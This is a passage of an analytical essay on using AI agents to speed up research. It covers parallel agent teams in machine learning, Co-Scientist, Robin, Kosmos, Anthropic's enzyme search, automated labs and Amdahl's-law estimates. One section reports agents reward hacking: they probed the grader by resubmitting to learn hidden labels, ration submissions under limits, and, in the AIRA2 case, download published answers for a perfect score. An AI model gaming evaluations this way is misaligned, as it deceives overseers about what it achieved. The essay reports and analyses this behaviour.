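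Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. The undirected team's result gives this some support, since it beat the researchers' score. But a few vague suggestions from people led the directed team to a much higher score still, and people also chose the problem, the score and the test data. The agents replaced most of the labour of trying out ideas, and Wen and colleagues found that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have.

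### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The researchers then applied the agents' two best methods to data from other subjects, where the task was to judge whether mathematics answers and code were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and its code score was about twice that of the researchers' own best method. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code. It relied on the student's own first guesses, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

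A full-scale trial was less successful. The team applied one of the methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system, and gained half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so nobody knows how the 0.97 method would have done. They suspect that their way of drawing out the large model's own preferences was too crude for the method to work. They may be right, but methods that agents find by trial and error on small models also tend to exploit features of those models and the data used, so some of the gain is likely to disappear when a laboratory scales up.

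### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent this. They made sure, for example, that correct and incorrect code was equally common at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone gave nothing away. None of them predicted what the agents did next:

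- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- On code, agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which of those groups contained more errors. They also simply ran the code against tests of their own to see whether it worked.
- Agents trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation.
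- Agents changed the prediction for a single example, resubmitted, and watched whether the score went up or down. This revealed the correct label. They saved the trick for the five examples they were least sure about.

The researchers patched the environment, and the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents had about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under any looser limit, they budgeted their submissions. Anthropic detected and disqualified the hacked entries, so they don't account for the 0.97.

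Testing on somewhat different data isn't a reliable safeguard either. Each subject had a second test set, which came from another source or had harder problems, and some of the shortcuts also worked on the second sets for mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing every method on datasets the agents have never worked with.

A similar problem turned up at Meta. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran a team of agents on 20 machine learning tasks, and it beat the best recorded result on 11 of them. The researchers then read through all the code and found problems with five of those 11 results. On a set of questions about company finances, the agent had downloaded the published answers and built a table to look them up, so it got a perfect score. Other cases were less blatant, such as starting from a model that had probably been trained on the test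 questions. The six sound results were mostly on tasks where agents had to train a model from scratch. Because copied answers and real improvements both raise the score, only a person or another program that reads the code can tell them apart.

### What extra workers add

Eight workers that never communicate may reach the same result as one worker, but sooner. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this on 30 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. They scored each system by the percentage of human entrants it would have beaten. In their full system, workers take promising solutions from a shared pool, alter or combine them, and put the results back. The table shows the scores after 72 hours.

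| Arrangement | Score after 72 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 63.5 |
| 8 GPUs, nothing shared | 65.2 |
| 4 GPUs, shared pool | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs, shared pool | 76.0 |
| 8 GPUs, shared pool, agents grade their own work | 56.3 |

Without sharing, the seven additional GPUs did almost nothing except save time. With sharing, eight GPUs outperformed one even for the same amount of computing, by 3.1 points after 24 GPU-hours and 7.5 after 144, probably because a varied pool is less likely to get stuck. But going from four GPUs to eight made no measurable difference.

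The bottom row may be the most useful to someone planning a run. There, the agents measured their own success, while in the other arrangements a separate program graded every solution on the same hidden data. With self-grading, eight GPUs did worse than one GPU with hidden grading, and their score stopped improving after the first day. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this mainly to lucky data splits and faulty evaluation code, which led the search towards solutions that only looked good.

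Gao's system, AutoScientists, also shares everything. Three of its nine agents study the results and propose experiments, and the other six run them. All nine can criticise a proposed experiment before it runs, and they regroup into new teams when progress stalls. On the autoresearch task, AutoScientists reached a loss of about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65 to reach the same loss. When both started from the same improved model, with the same list of known dead ends, AutoScientists found seven improvements in 93 experiments and the single agent found none in 100. The first of the seven changed the order of two steps inside the model, which the single agent never tried.

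These results are a little weaker than they look. One of the seven "improvements" was a remeasurement of the starting model. In three runs from scratch, AutoScientists ended at 0.9777, 0.9780 and 0.9795, a range that includes the 0.9790 the single agent reached after 50 experiments. The advantage when starting from a well-tuned model is more convincing, because there the single agent had clearly run out of ideas. The comparison also counts only experiments, not the agents' thinking and discussion, and AutoScientists does more of both.

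Team size made little difference on this task. Teams of two, four and nine agents finished within 0.0001 of one another, and a team of 14 did worse. On another task, predicting how mutations affect a viral protein's binding to human cells, the team of two did best and the team of 14 worst. On a third, predicting whether a drug would block a heart channel, the team of nine did best. The largest team did not do best on any of the three tasks, though most of these results are from single runs.

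Discussion between agents can also reduce the number of improvements they make. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) compared isolated workers, who report only to a main agent, with a team whose members confer before they run anything. Over 50 rounds, the isolated workers made seven improvements and the team made three. The team's changes were more varied and complex, though, and a simple count treats a small adjustment the same as a major redesign. Isolated workers may well be the better choice for a short run on a simple task.

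For larger budgets, several small teams of agents seem to work better than one large team or many agents working alone. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) grouped 100 agents in different ways on tasks that a program could score, and kept only the best solution. Ten teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

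A simple formula explains most of this. If the scores of separate attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* attempts scores μ + σ*a* on average, where *a* is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. On one of the tasks, agents working alone averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. Working together raised the average score by far more than having fewer attempts lowered the expected best score. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, and its members tend to copy one another. In one smaller team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. The formula correctly predicted the winner on nine of the 12 tasks, and was less accurate where many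 attempts failed outright.

Wang and colleagues also found that teams did worse with one agent in charge on the three tasks where they compared teams with and without a leader, because workers waited for instructions and couldn't see one another's findings. This seems to conflict with the success of isolated workers under a main agent. Wang's agents worked for 12 hours, which gives shared findings more time to become useful. That may explain the difference, but nobody has tested it directly.

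### Choices to make before a run

A laboratory has to decide how many experiments to run at a time. A large batch suits questions that don't depend on one another, such as which of six widths is best. Testing every combination of settings in a grid soon requires many runs, since two settings with three values each need nine runs but six need 729. If the agent's thinking takes up much of each cycle, extra GPUs will sit idle. With four GPUs, for example, AutoScientists ran experiments only 2.18 times as fast as with one. When experiments vary in length, starting a new one whenever a GPU becomes free is better than waiting for the whole batch to finish.

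For a fixed budget of *C* GPU-hours, Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that the best number of workers is √(γ*C*/β), where γ and β are constants fitted to trial runs. Doubling the budget therefore multiplies the best number of workers by about 1.4. For a budget of 128 GPU-hours, the fitted constants give eight workers for 16 hours with Gemini 3.0, but about four workers for 32 hours with the newer Gemini 3.1, so a laboratory has to repeat the trial runs when it changes models. The formula also does not account for the value of finishing early, so someone who needs an answer by morning would reasonably use more workers and accept some waste.

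A researcher running many agents needs to keep the agents' ideas diverse from the start. The researcher can give each agent a different direction in a sentence or two, leave the details to the agent, and check every few hours how many kinds of idea are still being pursued. Gao and colleagues suggest treating duplicate proposals and repeats of failed approaches as signs that there are too many agents, and a queue full of similar ideas as a sign that more agents should look for new directions. With dozens of agents, it makes sense to split them into separate teams that can't see one another's work until the end.

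Agents in a team should share failures as well as successes. Wen and colleagues tried several ways of doing this, and copying all the findings into every agent's workspace worked best. Agents that had to search a database looked only for what they already had in mind. Each note should record the random seed and the type of chip, so that nobody credits an idea with an improvement that came from the seed or a faster chip.

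Sharing also spreads mistakes, because if one agent announces a lucky result as the new best model, all the others start building on it. AutoScientists guards against this by comparing each gain with the noise between seeds. It accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations immediately, but repeats a smaller one with a new seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the current best. With the noise Gao measured, any gain below about 0.0015 would need a second run, including the 0.001 gain from the optimiser in the 16-GPU run.

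Researchers should write down the stopping rule before the run begins, because one more hour always seems like a small addition. In the 16-GPU run, the last 210 experiments, nearly a quarter of those submitted, brought almost no improvement. AutoScientists reconsiders its directions after about ten experiments in a row without an improvement, which is a sensible first step. If new directions don't help either, and the remaining gains are smaller than the noise, the GPUs are better used to repeat the best few results with new seeds. The researcher can then test the winner once, on data that no agent has been able to query.

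## Laboratory sciences, where ideas are fast and tests are slow

An agent that trains a small language model can test an idea within minutes. A biologist testing whether a drug kills leukaemia cells has to obtain the drug, grow the cells, treat them and wait. Agents can speed up the thinking before that test and the analysis after it, but they can't make the cells divide faster, and tests in animals and patients take even longer. So in the laboratory sciences, agents mostly work on hypotheses and analyses in parallel, and someone has to choose the few hypotheses to test in the lab.

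*Nature* published papers on two such systems on 19 May 2026. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist proposes and ranks hypotheses before testing. Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses the data from the tests.

### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a system that starts from a research goal in plain English, with any constraints the scientist wants to add. Six kinds of agent, all built on Google's Gemini models, then work on the goal:

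- Generation agents read the literature and hold simulated debates to come up with hypotheses.
- Reflection agents review each hypothesis, using web search. Without search, the system was prone to hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible.
- Proximity agents measure how similar the hypotheses are.
- Ranking agents compare hypotheses in a tournament.
- Evolution agents combine, simplify or extend the better ones.
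- Meta-review agents work out why hypotheses win or lose, pass this on to the other agents, and write an overview for the scientist.

The tournament gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, as in chess. In the standard version, a hypothesis rated *D* points above another should beat it with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), so a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time. Across 203 research goals, the ratings kept rising as the system spent more time on a goal. But a language model judges the matches, so rising ratings mean that the model favors later hypotheses more often, whether or not they are more likely to be true.

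Human experts saw a much smaller difference. Biomedical researchers set 11 goals and ranked the output of four AI systems on each from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist did best, with an average rank of 2.36, but random ranking would have given each system an average of 2.5.

### From 2,300 drugs to eight

Laboratory results matter more than rankings. Co-Scientist searched a list of approved drugs for ones that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The full list covered 2,300 drugs and 34 types of cancer, or 78,200 possible pairings. Oncologists read the 30 top-ranked candidates for this leukaemia and picked five to test, of which three reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. The team then asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier evidence of working against the disease. Experts chose three of these to test, and one worked.

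Four of the eight tests succeeded. With so few tests, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84% (a 95% confidence interval). The main results also have no comparison group, such as drugs that oncologists chose without the system, so they can't show how much Co-Scientist improved the choice of drugs.

KIRA6 was the drug that worked in the second round, but "worked" leaves out a lot of detail. The table lists the concentration of KIRA6 that halved cell survival in each cell type, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

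| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not this leukaemia, used as a control) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells, and suggest that the drug may suit leukaemias made up of primitive, stem-like cells. This is a reasonable lead, but two of the four leukaemia lines needed roughly five and ten times the concentration that halved the control cells. At those doses, the drug would harm the control cells more than the leukaemia cells.

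Results in cultured cells also may not hold in patients. Binimetinib, one of the three successes in the first round, had already shown limited benefit on its own in a trial with patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to patients earlier in the disease, and only another trial can show whether that would help.

### Two drugs against three

In the liver-fibrosis case, the two drugs Gary Peltz chose failed, while two of Co-Scientist's three succeeded. The tests used organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells. Co-Scientist had proposed targets among the proteins that control which genes are active, and experts selected the top three. The system then named drugs that act on them. One of the two effective drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States to treat cancer, which would shorten the path to a trial.

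This is a better comparison than the leukaemia tests because a specialist's picks went through the same kind of assay, but it covers only five drugs. If two of the five were bound to work and chance alone decided whose list they were on, both would be on the system's list three times in ten. The result is encouraging for this disease, but it doesn't show that Co-Scientist chooses drugs better than a liver specialist does.

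### An answer the laboratory already had

The antibiotic-resistance case involved no new experiment. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade studying a family of mobile DNA elements that carry resistance genes between bacteria. They wanted to know how the same elements could appear in very different species. Their answer, which was still unpublished, was that the elements build their own protein shell and use tails from various viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter.

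In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Two days later it returned five possible explanations and ranked the team's own first. According to Google DeepMind, Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and the company confirmed that it did not.

This is good evidence that the system can generate a hypothesis worth testing and rank it first. Comparing two days with ten years is less fair. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the ten years as the time the team took both to form the hypothesis and to validate it by experiment, and Co-Scientist did only the first part. It also received a well-posed question from people who had learned over years which question to ask. If Penadés had asked it in 2015, he might have avoided several wrong turns, but his team would still have had to do the experiments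 that showed the explanation was right. He and Peltz are both co-authors of the Co-Scientist paper, so a similar test by an independent team would add valuable evidence.

### Robin and the analysis after the test

Robin connects agents that search the literature with agents that analyse data, so it can propose an experiment, interpret the results and propose the next one. The abstract of its *Nature* paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026), calls the approach "semi-autonomous", since people still do the bench work.

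FutureHouse used Robin to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris, and selected drugs that might do so. Tests in human retinal cells supported two of them. One was ripasudil, which doctors already use for other purposes. The other, KL001, acts on the cells' daily rhythm, and FutureHouse (2025) knew of no earlier proposal to treat the disease that way. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, and its analysis of the data pointed to the gene ABCA1 as a possible new drug target.

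The parallel work was partly in the analysis, where the system analysed the same data in several independent runs and then drew a consensus from them, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*. This protects against an odd choice in any one run, but gives little protection against a mistake that every run makes, such as trusting a mislabelled sample. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts working from the same raw data confirmed the agents' conclusions, which is a stronger check because people and agents probably make different mistakes.

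Neither drug has become a treatment. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the FutureHouse team said the finding still needs further validation and isn't a bold leap like AlphaGo's move 37 in Go.

### Kosmos: many analyses of one dataset

When the data already exist, agents can do much more before anyone has to return to the bench. Kosmos, which grew out of the work at FutureHouse, takes a dataset and a broad goal and runs in cycles for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). In each cycle, several agents analyse the data or search the literature in parallel and write what they learn into a shared, structured record, which Kosmos uses to choose the next cycle's tasks. A full run involves about 200 agent tasks, and on average the agents write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers.

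Every statement in the final report links to the code or the paper behind it, so that a reader can check it. Independent scientists did this for 102 statements and judged 81 of them, or 79.4%, to be accurate. Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of statement:

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
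| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

Scientists would most like to have the system's interpretations of the results, but about two in five were wrong. A team using a system like this should probably spot-check its analyses and treat its interpretations as hypotheses that still need testing.

The scientists who supplied the data reported that the number of valuable findings grew roughly in proportion to the number of cycles, up to the 20 the team tried. In the 16-GPU run on a language model, by contrast, most of the gain came early. A rich biological dataset may contain more separate things to find than a small training program has settings to improve. But if accuracy stays the same, the number of false statements also grows in proportion, and so does the time someone needs to check them.

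### Anthropic's 950 agents

Anthropic's September 2026 search is the largest of these projects by number of agents. It concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, some of which biologists have adapted into useful tools. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that they tried it because programs that search huge databases for relatives of a known enzyme system find only features that someone defined in advance. An expert who looks at the raw sequences may notice something unexpected, but no expert can look at all of them.

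*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team's single brief was to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. From about 200,000 groups of enzymes, they scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and they filed 19 reports for people to read.

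A researcher can read nineteen reports in a morning, whereas the three hundred write-ups would take twenty-five hours. The agents did most of the selection themselves, so nobody knows what they discarded unless someone reads a sample of the rejected candidates.

An agent made the find during a side investigation, while reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. It noticed a repeating pattern, counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind today's gene-editing tools. In CRISPR, an array of repeats stores the guides that direct an enzyme to its target.

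Laboratory work then showed that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the array is active. The team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs. The search took less than a day, but finding out what the system does could take years.

### Who made the discovery?

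Anthropic wrote that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the enzyme system. Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that he had been working on it for four years. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports his suspicion that Claude had benefited from his research, because he and his colleagues had often used it in that work.

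Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) gives a fuller account of Mestre's position. He had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, and he calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, which he says he can't demonstrate. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic did not answer CNN's request for comment.

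The dispute mixes two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the agents spotted the pattern during the search. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show an agent spotting it in the raw DNA, which outsiders could check if they had the transcripts. The second is whether something in the model's training or in the brief had made it more likely to look there. The transcripts can't show that. Until outsiders have dated copies of Mestre's drafts and Anthropic's records of what went into the model's training data, they can't tell whether this was a coincidence.

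Other biologists ask how much of the result was due to the people involved. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems do "grunt work" very well if specialists direct them, and pointed out that the paper's six authors include four senior molecular biologists. For example, a person chose reverse transcriptases, which were already a good bet. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* quotes a widely shared post by another biologist, who argued that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, was more positive and called the work "genuinely intriguing".

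The division of labour matters more than credit in judging whether AI augments researchers. People chose the enzyme family, agents did a search that no person could have done by hand, and people then read 19 reports and ran the bench tests. The word "autonomous" accurately describes only the search.

### What robots can do, and what they cost

Automation is the obvious way to speed up slow tests. Scientific American reports that the A-Lab in Berkeley now completes its cycles roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the lab, says this speed also changes how people think, because someone who waits three months for an answer loses interest in the question.

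Robots do best with samples that come in standard containers and go through the same few steps. The A-Lab's samples are powders in small crucibles. Ginkgo's modular carts can link more than 100 pieces of equipment and move 384-sample plates through them in whatever order a scientist programs. At Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, robots treat and photograph cells on 1,536-well plates and can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, or about 1,400 plates if each well counts as one experiment.

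An agent can also work with equipment that is only partly automated. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor that deposits thin films from gas. Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of layered materials, and the reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to them. Work on live animals or patients, where drugs often fail, doesn't fit this pattern.

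More ambitious automated labs cost far more. The Innovative Genomics Institute, which studies the microbes in cows' guts to reduce methane, has a $1 million setup that needs one automation engineer and one microbiologist. The Ginkgo system at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory cost $47 million. A university department could perhaps afford the first but hardly the second, so Ginkgo also sells remote access to its robots and quotes a price for each experiment.

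Savings are harder to establish than prices. OpenAI's agent, working with Ginkgo's robots, cut the cost of making proteins by 40% compared with a published benchmark. Lila Sciences, a start-up, claims in its own case study to have developed an experimental cancer therapy at about 1% of the cost of the leading effort.

### The A-Lab's disputed materials

The A-Lab's 2023 paper shows that a laboratory's robots can work properly even when its interpretation of the results is flawed. The laboratory tried to make 58 compounds that computer models predicted to be stable, and reported making 41 of them in 17 days. Software identified each product by comparing its x-ray pattern with the pattern expected from the predicted compound.

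Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reexamined those patterns and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Their main objection was that the predictions assumed each element sits in its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas in a real sample two similar elements often share the same positions at random. They argued that about two thirds of the reported successes were probably disordered compounds of this kind that chemists already knew. The ordered and disordered versions of a compound can give very similar x-ray patterns, so software that considers only the ordered version will report a match.

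Ceder's team replied that the paper was meant to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do, and conceded that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully. The correction to the paper came later. The reply is fair about the robots, which did mix and heat the powders and produce samples. But the paper's main claim was about new materials, and that claim depended more on the analysis than on the mixing. The same flaw in the analysis affected sample after sample, so running more of them would have produced more false successes at the same rate. Sending a few samples to a crystallographer in the first week might have exposed the flaw.

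### The validation bottleneck

Google DeepMind's July 2026 essay centers on the imbalance between fast ideas and slow tests. It borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that science advances by conjectures and refutations. Agents have made conjectures easy to produce, but refuting one usually still takes equipment, staff and time. The essay argues that the gap between ideas and tests is widening outside fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof. Many scientists already struggle to get time on the facilities they need, and agents will lengthen the queue.

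It suggests that governments could put more money into the laboratories that public research bodies already own, and rent out bench space or instrument time to people who want to test a prediction. It also suggests partnerships with AI companies. DeepMind, for example, has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and pays for some independent scientists to test hypotheses they developed with Co-Scientist.

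The second group concerns automated laboratories, which the essay predicts will cost more than a single research group or institution can afford. It recommends central facilities that outside scientists can apply to use, as they do at American national laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of such sites. DeepMind makes the agents that would supply these laboratories with ideas to test, so it stands to gain from public spending on them, but scientists waiting for instrument time would gain too.

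Adding laboratory capacity shortens the wait to start an experiment, but not the experiment itself. Suppose agents propose 500 candidates and a laboratory can start a batch of 50 tests each month, with each test taking a month. The last results arrive after ten months. With ten times the capacity, all the results arrive after one month, and adding more capacity beyond that would not produce them sooner.

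### Can better selection replace tests?

The other way to shorten the queue is to test fewer candidates. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences argues that most Nobel-worthy discoveries were limited by intelligence rather than by how many experiments people could run. If he is right, an agent that picks the right 10 candidates would be more useful than a robot that tests 10,000.

Drug combinations make the best case for this view. With 2,300 drugs, there are about 2.6 million possible pairs and 2 billion sets of three. Even at Recursion's top rate of 2.2 million experiments a week, testing every set of three once, at one dose and in one type of cell, would take almost 18 years, so researchers or an AI system must choose which to test. Co-Scientist chose seven combinations for leukaemia, and in one of the two cell lines most of them worked better than expected from the drugs' separate effects. In the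 other line the results were mixed, with some drugs working against each other. Gottweis and colleagues conclude that the system could find useful combinations without large-scale screening. That is possible, but a test of seven combinations without a comparison group can't show whether the system chose better than an oncologist would have.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed small proteins intended to bind to 15 different targets. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs worked, or about 27%. Anthropic puts the field's success rate at 10 to 15%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, which also reports that two outside firms made and tested the proteins.

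If a share *p* of the candidates work, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one of *n* works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory needs to test 23 designs when *p* is 12.5%, but only 10 when it is 27%. Better selection could therefore save more than half of the tests for each target, although the tests still took weeks.

Whether the total number of tests falls depends on how many more targets laboratories pursue. If designing proteins becomes so easy that they pursue ten times as many targets, they will need more than four times as many tests as before, even at the better success rate. DeepMind's argument still holds in that case, though the bottleneck is less severe than one would expect from counting hypotheses alone.

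Selection can also move the bottleneck to a later stage. A protein that binds its target in a test tube may still be toxic or break down in the body. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute, complains that his field fails 90% of the time. He thinks it could either run far more experiments at the same failure rate or build more accurate models of disease. More accurate models would improve selection, but building them also takes experimental data. Co-Scientist has a related weakness. It learns from published papers, and laboratories seldom publish their failures, so it may have much less information about what doesn't work than an experienced chemist.

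A laboratory that relies on an agent's ranking should use some of its test capacity to check that ranking. It can mix the agent's top choices with candidates picked by a specialist and a few picked at random, without telling the person running the tests which are which. This check requires more candidates than were tested in the liver-fibrosis case. The laboratory would need about 150 from each source to reliably detect that the agent had doubled the success rate from one in eight to one in four. Few groups can test that many in one project, but a group that records the source of every candidate will reach that number over several projects. It should also publish the failures so that later agents searching the literature could avoid them.

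## Working out how much faster research becomes

A laboratory that tests fewer candidates, or tests them with robots, shortens one stage of its work. How much sooner the whole project finishes depends on how much of the total time that stage took. Computer engineers work this out with Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part being accelerated, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. However large *s* gets, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*). Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of a project where reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by slightly less than 5%.

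### A project of 100 days

Suppose a project takes 100 days: 10 on ideas, 30 on code and analysis, 40 on experiments, and 20 on review and writing. The table shows how each stage changes as the team uses agents more.

| Stage | Before | Ideas, code and analysis 10 times faster | Experiments also run in parallel | Checking added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code and analysis | 30 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
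| Experiments | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Review and writing | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Checking the agents' work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total days** | **100** | **64** | **34** | **44** |
| **Speed-up** | **1** | **1.6** | **2.9** | **2.3** |

In the second column of figures, *p* is 0.4 and *s* is 10, so the formula gives 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6. A model that did the same work 100 times faster, instead of 10, would save only another 3.6 days.

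Running experiments in parallel saves much more time, if none depends on another's result. The 40 days might consist of eight five-day experiments in a row. With enough equipment to run four at a time, the team can do them in two batches and finish in ten days.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that checking takes ten days. If checking took longer than the 30 days saved by running experiments in parallel, the team would have finished sooner by running them one at a time. After the changes, review and writing take 20 of the 44 days. Halving that time would save ten days, while making ideas, code and analysis instantaneous would save four.

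To apply the formula to a real project, a team needs to know how long each stage of a similar finished project took, preferably from dated notebooks and files, since people remember time spent working better than time spent waiting. The formula assumes that the stages follow one another. If someone drafts the paper while the experiments run, only the longest chain of dependent steps determines the total time.

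If a team can overlap its projects, the number it finishes in a year depends on how long each one keeps its people busy. In the last column, agents and equipment do most of the work for 14 days and people are busy for 30, so the team could finish a project every 30 days. If people used to be busy for 60 of the 100 days, because the experiments mostly ran by themselves, the team's output has doubled, and it would have tripled without the checking.

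### Time spent waiting for other people

The 100 days exclude the wait for funding. Blekhman says successful grant proposals take 12 to 18 months from submission to award. With a one-year wait, the project takes 465 days without agents and 409 with them, a speed-up of 1.14. If the funder decided in four weeks, as Blekhman would like, the project would take 128 days without agents.

Blekhman lists many more delays in biomedicine: getting approval for work on people and animals, arranging legal agreements between universities, breeding mice with the right genes, and finding reviewers. He argues that AI currently shortens almost none of these delays, so institutions have to. His best example is Capable, a start-up in San Francisco that announced a laboratory able to produce experimental data on an AI-designed drug in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform uses AI to design drugs.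 The company also built its own facility for animal tests, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

This is a strong argument about how long one project takes, but a weaker one about a whole laboratory, because scientists do other work while a funder reads their proposal. The 5% is only an illustration, and agents can accelerate a far larger share of the work in a field that relies mainly on existing data.

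### Four stages multiplied together

Economists ask a broader question, which is how AI changes the rate at which a field produces knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues, whose four stages of research and case for human judgement came up earlier, start from a standard equation:

new ideas per period = ω × *A* × *S*

*A* is the stock of existing ideas, *S* is the number of scientists, and ω is their productivity. Existing ideas appear in the equation because researchers make new ideas by combining old ones. Agrawal and colleagues then split productivity into four factors, ω = α × β × γ × δ:

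- α is the probability that the team comes up with a question in a given period.
- β measures how good the team is at finding an idea that might answer it. The probability of finding one is roughly β × *A*.
- γ is the probability that a design succeeds when the team tests it.
- δ is the number of tests that one scientist can do in a period.

A hypothetical team has a 20% chance of a good question each month and a 10% chance of an idea to go with it. One design in 100 works, and a scientist can test 50 a month, so each scientist adds 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.01 successes a month. The team needs about 100 tests to find a design that works, so two scientists are enough to run them in a month. Together they average one success every 50 months.

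If AI doubles the team's chance of finding an idea, the same two people succeed every 25 months. If it doubles the success rate of designs instead, output per scientist also doubles, but only because one person can now do the testing. Successes still come every 50 months, because the model assumes that a team always has enough people to run its tests. So the model doesn't fit well for a laboratory with a long queue of tests waiting to be run, like many of those in the previous section.

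Multiplying the stages assumes that doubling any one of them has the same effect on output, and doubling all four would multiply output by 16. If agents produce twice as many ideas but the resulting designs succeed half as often, productivity doesn't change. A very slow stage lowers the product, as Agrawal and colleagues intend, but a large enough improvement elsewhere can always make up for it.

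The formula can't hold for very large improvements because two of its factors are probabilities, which can't exceed 1. A team that already has a question every other month can at most double α. The exact probability of finding an idea is 1 − e^(−β*A*), and β*A* is a good approximation only when it is small. Raising β*A* from 0.1 to 1 raises the probability from about 9.5% to 63%, a 6.6-fold increase rather than the tenfold increase the approximation gives.

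### The share of scientists who can use AI

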